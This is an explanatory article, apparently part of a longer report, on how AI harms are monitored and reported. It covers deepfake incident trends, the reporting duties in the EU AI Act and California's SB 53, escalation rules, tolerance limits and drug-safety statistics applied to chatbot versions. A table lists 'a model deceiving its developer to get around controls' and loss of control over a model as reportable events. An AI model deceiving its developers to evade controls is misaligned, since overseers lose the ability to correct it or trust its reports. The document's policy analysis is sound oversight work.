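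Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven, because nobody knows how many people make them. The researchers used a proxy for exposure, the number of "stars" (bookmarks) that programmers had given eight open-source deepfake tools on GitHub, giving less weight to older stars. They also adjusted for how often people searched Google for "deepfake". Among 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, they found a lasting increase that began in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged.

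This result held when the researchers changed the model's settings, but none of those changes tested whether stars measure use. A person who makes a deepfake with a commercial app adds no star. If people moved from open-source tools to apps, growing use would look like growing risk in the model. Under the six-phase rules, deepfakes since 2022 counted as endemic and mitigated, but the researchers judged them "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the problem at its root.

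### What the law makes companies report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reports that by November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea required incident reporting specifically for general-purpose AI. China's 2023 rules require companies to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. The European and Californian laws define reportable events in more detail.

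| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Developers of the most powerful models |
| Events | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Catastrophic harm, theft of a model or loss of control over it that hurts someone, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls |
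| Size | "Serious", with no number | For a catastrophe, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 or later. Since August 2025, the EU has separately required companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

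The fixed deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so they shorten the reporting delay but not the detection delay. If a company takes a month to notice a fault, the authorities may not hear of it for another 15 days.

Neither law treats a rise in the rate of harm as an event. In the earlier example, a chatbot's new version harms 200 people a day instead of 100. More than 50 additional people are harmed within a day, but in separate conversations, so the harms would hardly count as a single incident under SB 53. In Europe, a serious injury might be reportable by itself if the law covered the chatbot and someone connected the injury with it, but the company would still have no duty to notice that such injuries had doubled.

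### Ten incidents and an escalation rule

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps systematically in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. They wrote rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied them to ten cases. The criteria are whether AI contributed, whether the event belongs to a short list that always needs a response, whether it shares a cause with earlier incidents, how severe it was and whether it crossed borders. Under these rules, five cases needed a full response and two needed a lower-level alert. They discarded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a role.

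The rules worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, but less well for harms that accumulate. For example, users of the chatbot Grok made sexual images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. An assessor who looked at one image at a time would rate each as a moderate harm and escalate none of them. The AI Incident Database has the opposite problem because it counts the whole episode as one incident, the same as a fake photograph of a lost puppy that scammers used to ask a Florida couple for money.

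Grouping incidents with the same cause helped, and the researchers escalated both the Grok case and one about psychological harm from chatbots. Neither case reached the required level in any single category of harm on their numbered severity scale, but the researchers judged the combined harm to be severe.

Gomez and colleagues then compared their results with the texts of the laws and identified four weaknesses:

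- Most reporting duties begin only after confirmed harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model is not enough unless it leads to death, injury or property damage. By contrast, countries must tell the World Health Organization about a single case of smallpox.
- The laws assess incidents one at a time. EU rules for banks, by contrast, require them to combine computer failures that have the same cause.
- Some thresholds are too vague to test, such as "serious" harm to health. Others are so high that they exclude a data breach causing psychological harm to many of 10,000 users.
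- The laws assume that an incident has a beginning and an end. Widespread emotional dependence on chatbots has neither.

The researchers based these criticisms on reading the laws, since they applied only their own rules to the ten cases. They also admit that other assessors might have classified some cases differently. Still, a definition that refers to a single incident cannot cover a harm that consists of a higher rate.

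### Tolerance limits

For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance limits*. Banks already accept that some fraud will occur and escalate when losses exceed a set level. An AI company would similarly measure how common a harm is and report an unusual change in its rate, severity or distribution. This would first require shared definitions of harm and continuous measurement.

In effect, the proposal would turn an alert into a legal duty. The paper does not work out the statistics, but the methods described earlier suggest that developers could meet such limits. In the example where 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis, checking 400 flagged users a week measured that share to within about 0.009 percentage points. A CUSUM with an average run length of 260 weeks would detect a rise of one fifth, to 0.084%, in one or two weeks. With 10 user reports a week, a rise of the same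 proportion would take about 30 weeks to detect. Both delays would be somewhat longer in practice, because the number of people in distress varies for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the statistics. If a company compares each quarter with the one before and reports only rises above 20%, a harm can grow by 5% every quarter and become 48% more common after two years without ever triggering a report. The baseline should therefore stay fixed unless there is a good reason to change it. A limit on changes also does nothing about harm that already exists, so regulators would need a separate limit on the level of harm.

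Nobody has agreed on such baselines yet. NIST, the US standards agency, held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), divides monitoring into six kinds: whether the system works as intended, whether the service runs reliably, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on people.

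Participants said they lacked standards for what to measure and how, and asked how to set baselines and thresholds. They complained that vendors release new features faster than customers can arrange to monitor them. One said the incidents people track are "so dependent on news coverage". Pop-up surveys were unlikely to help, because most people ignore them and those who answer are mostly unhappy.

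The report also raises the problem of harms that are spread over thousands of people and cannot be observed in any one of them. It offers no method for detecting such harms, and its scope excludes broad social indicators, where they might appear. It is a useful catalog of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how well any form of monitoring works.

### How well drug-safety data match AI data

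Drug-safety methods suit AI in some respects and not in others.

Evidence about a drug keeps accumulating because the drug usually stays the same for decades, but a chatbot may change every few weeks. With one report a week, detecting a 50% rise in reports takes about 22 weeks, and by then the company may have replaced the version responsible. The company can combine data from several versions, but only if the harm continues from one to the next.

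AI developers have exact records of how much their systems are used, while drug regulators lack such records for drugs. Outsiders have less information than either, because AI has no equivalent of the prescription figures that drug researchers can buy.

Drug regulators code adverse events with a shared dictionary, MedDRA, but each AI incident database uses its own criteria. OpenAI counts users who show signs of psychosis or mania, and Anthropic's researchers count conversations that might distort a user's beliefs. These categories overlap, but nobody can add the counts together or use them to tell which chatbot is safer.

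Disproportionality measures compare a product's reports with those of other products, so they work best when most of the others do not cause the event. A drug database contains thousands of different drugs, but there are only a few widely used chatbots, and their makers train them in similar ways. If all of them flatter users equally, none will have a ratio above 1.

Cases of AI harm are less independent than allergic reactions to a drug. One patient's reaction does not cause another's, but a faulty AI update reaches millions of people on the same day, and one popular post can prompt hundreds of complaints. For independent events at a constant rate, the variance of the counts equals their mean. In the two case studies by Abraham and colleagues, it was 12 to 14 times the mean, though some of that reflects growth over the years. Even if a company's variance were only three times the mean, each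 week's reports would provide about a third as much evidence, and detection would take roughly three times as long.

Outsiders can search a drug regulator's database but not an AI developer's logs. Gomez and colleagues note that developers can see a dangerous conversation but not what happened afterwards, while hospitals and others who can assess the harm cannot see the conversation. The vaccine researchers succeeded largely because health plans had records of both the vaccinations and what happened to patients afterwards.

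### A two-by-two table for model versions

A company could partly solve the shortage of comparison products by comparing a new version of its model with older ones. The table below shows such a comparison, with invented numbers.

| | Reports that the chatbot encouraged a delusion | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| New version | 60 | 1,940 |
| Older versions | 100 | 9,900 |

Delusions make up 3% of reports about the new version and 1% of reports about the other versions, so the proportional reporting ratio is 3. To build the table, the company has to attach the version to each report automatically, because few users know which version they used. It also has to code all reports the same way.

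Reporting delays could reverse the result. If reports of delusions take 30 days on average to arrive, because relatives often send them, and other reports arrive the same day, only about 20% of the delusion reports will have arrived two weeks after release. The new version would then have 12 such reports out of 1,952, a ratio of 0.6, and would look safer than its predecessors even though it triples the harm. Comparing it with the first two weeks of each older version would correct for the delay.

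An improvement can cause a false alarm. If a new version is no more likely to encourage delusions but makes half as many ordinary mistakes, it would get 20 delusion reports and 990 others, instead of 20 and 1,980. The ratio would double from 1 to 2, which is high enough for an alert under the usual rule for drugs.

Companies often give new versions to paying customers first, so the mix of users can change too. Publicity around a release can also distort the ratio, as it does for drugs.

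The company can avoid some of these errors by using its usage figures. If the new version in the table had 10 million conversations and the older ones had 50 million, the new version has 6 delusion reports per million conversations and the older ones have 2. The version with fewer ordinary mistakes has the same rate as the older ones, 2 per million, so the false alarm disappears. An A/B test would also remove differences between the versions' users. A developer therefore has little reason to rely on disproportionality, which is mainly useful to outsiders, who have reports but no usage figures.

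### For and against compulsory reporting

California's self-driving rules are the best evidence for compulsory reporting. Collisions are reported within days under these rules, whereas incidents took months on average to reach the AI Incident Database. The official record is also far more complete and includes mileage. Voluntary reporting is unlikely to match this because companies have little incentive to disclose incidents, as participants told Rao and colleagues. A shared record could also reveal a problem that affects several companies' models but causes too few cases at any one company to be noticed.

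Opponents of mandatory reporting can point to the cost to governments as well as companies. Governments would need staff to read the reports, and the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of just $10 million in 2024, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues. They favor reporting, but warn that broad or ambiguous duties could overwhelm the system with poor reports. They would begin by requiring reports of narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest voluntary.

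Reporting requirements could produce a flood of reports. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 1,629 people per million users each week, most of them wrongly. If a company with 800 million weekly users had to report every flag, it would send 1.3 million reports a week. In less than five weeks, it would send more reports than the FDA's seven databases received in a year, which was about 6 million.

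Privacy is a further objection, because reports about conversations can identify people even without their names. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of what an AI agent did might be enough to do so. Companies also fear that regulators or plaintiffs will use the reports against them. Wei and Heim note that the threat of fines discourages voluntary reports, so one system rarely works well for both learning and punishment. US aviation separates the two. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects voluntary safety reports and protects the identity of those who send them. This would be harder for AI because there are so few leading developers that a report's details would often reveal which one was involved.

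Limiting compulsory reports to severe single events would answer many of these objections, but it would leave out harms that accumulate. For those, regulators could ask for regular counts of how many people used each version, how many the classifier flagged, and what share human reviewers confirmed. Companies could report these figures in a few lines without having to share any conversations. A public reporting system that combines individual complaints, as Dai and colleagues propose, could provide an independent check.

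Companies would still have a reason not to search their logs for harm, because one that searches carefully will report more than one that barely searches, and may face lawsuits and bad press as a result. A law that requires companies to report the harm they find therefore also needs to require them to search for it. It should set a minimum size for the audit and require someone outside the company to check the results.
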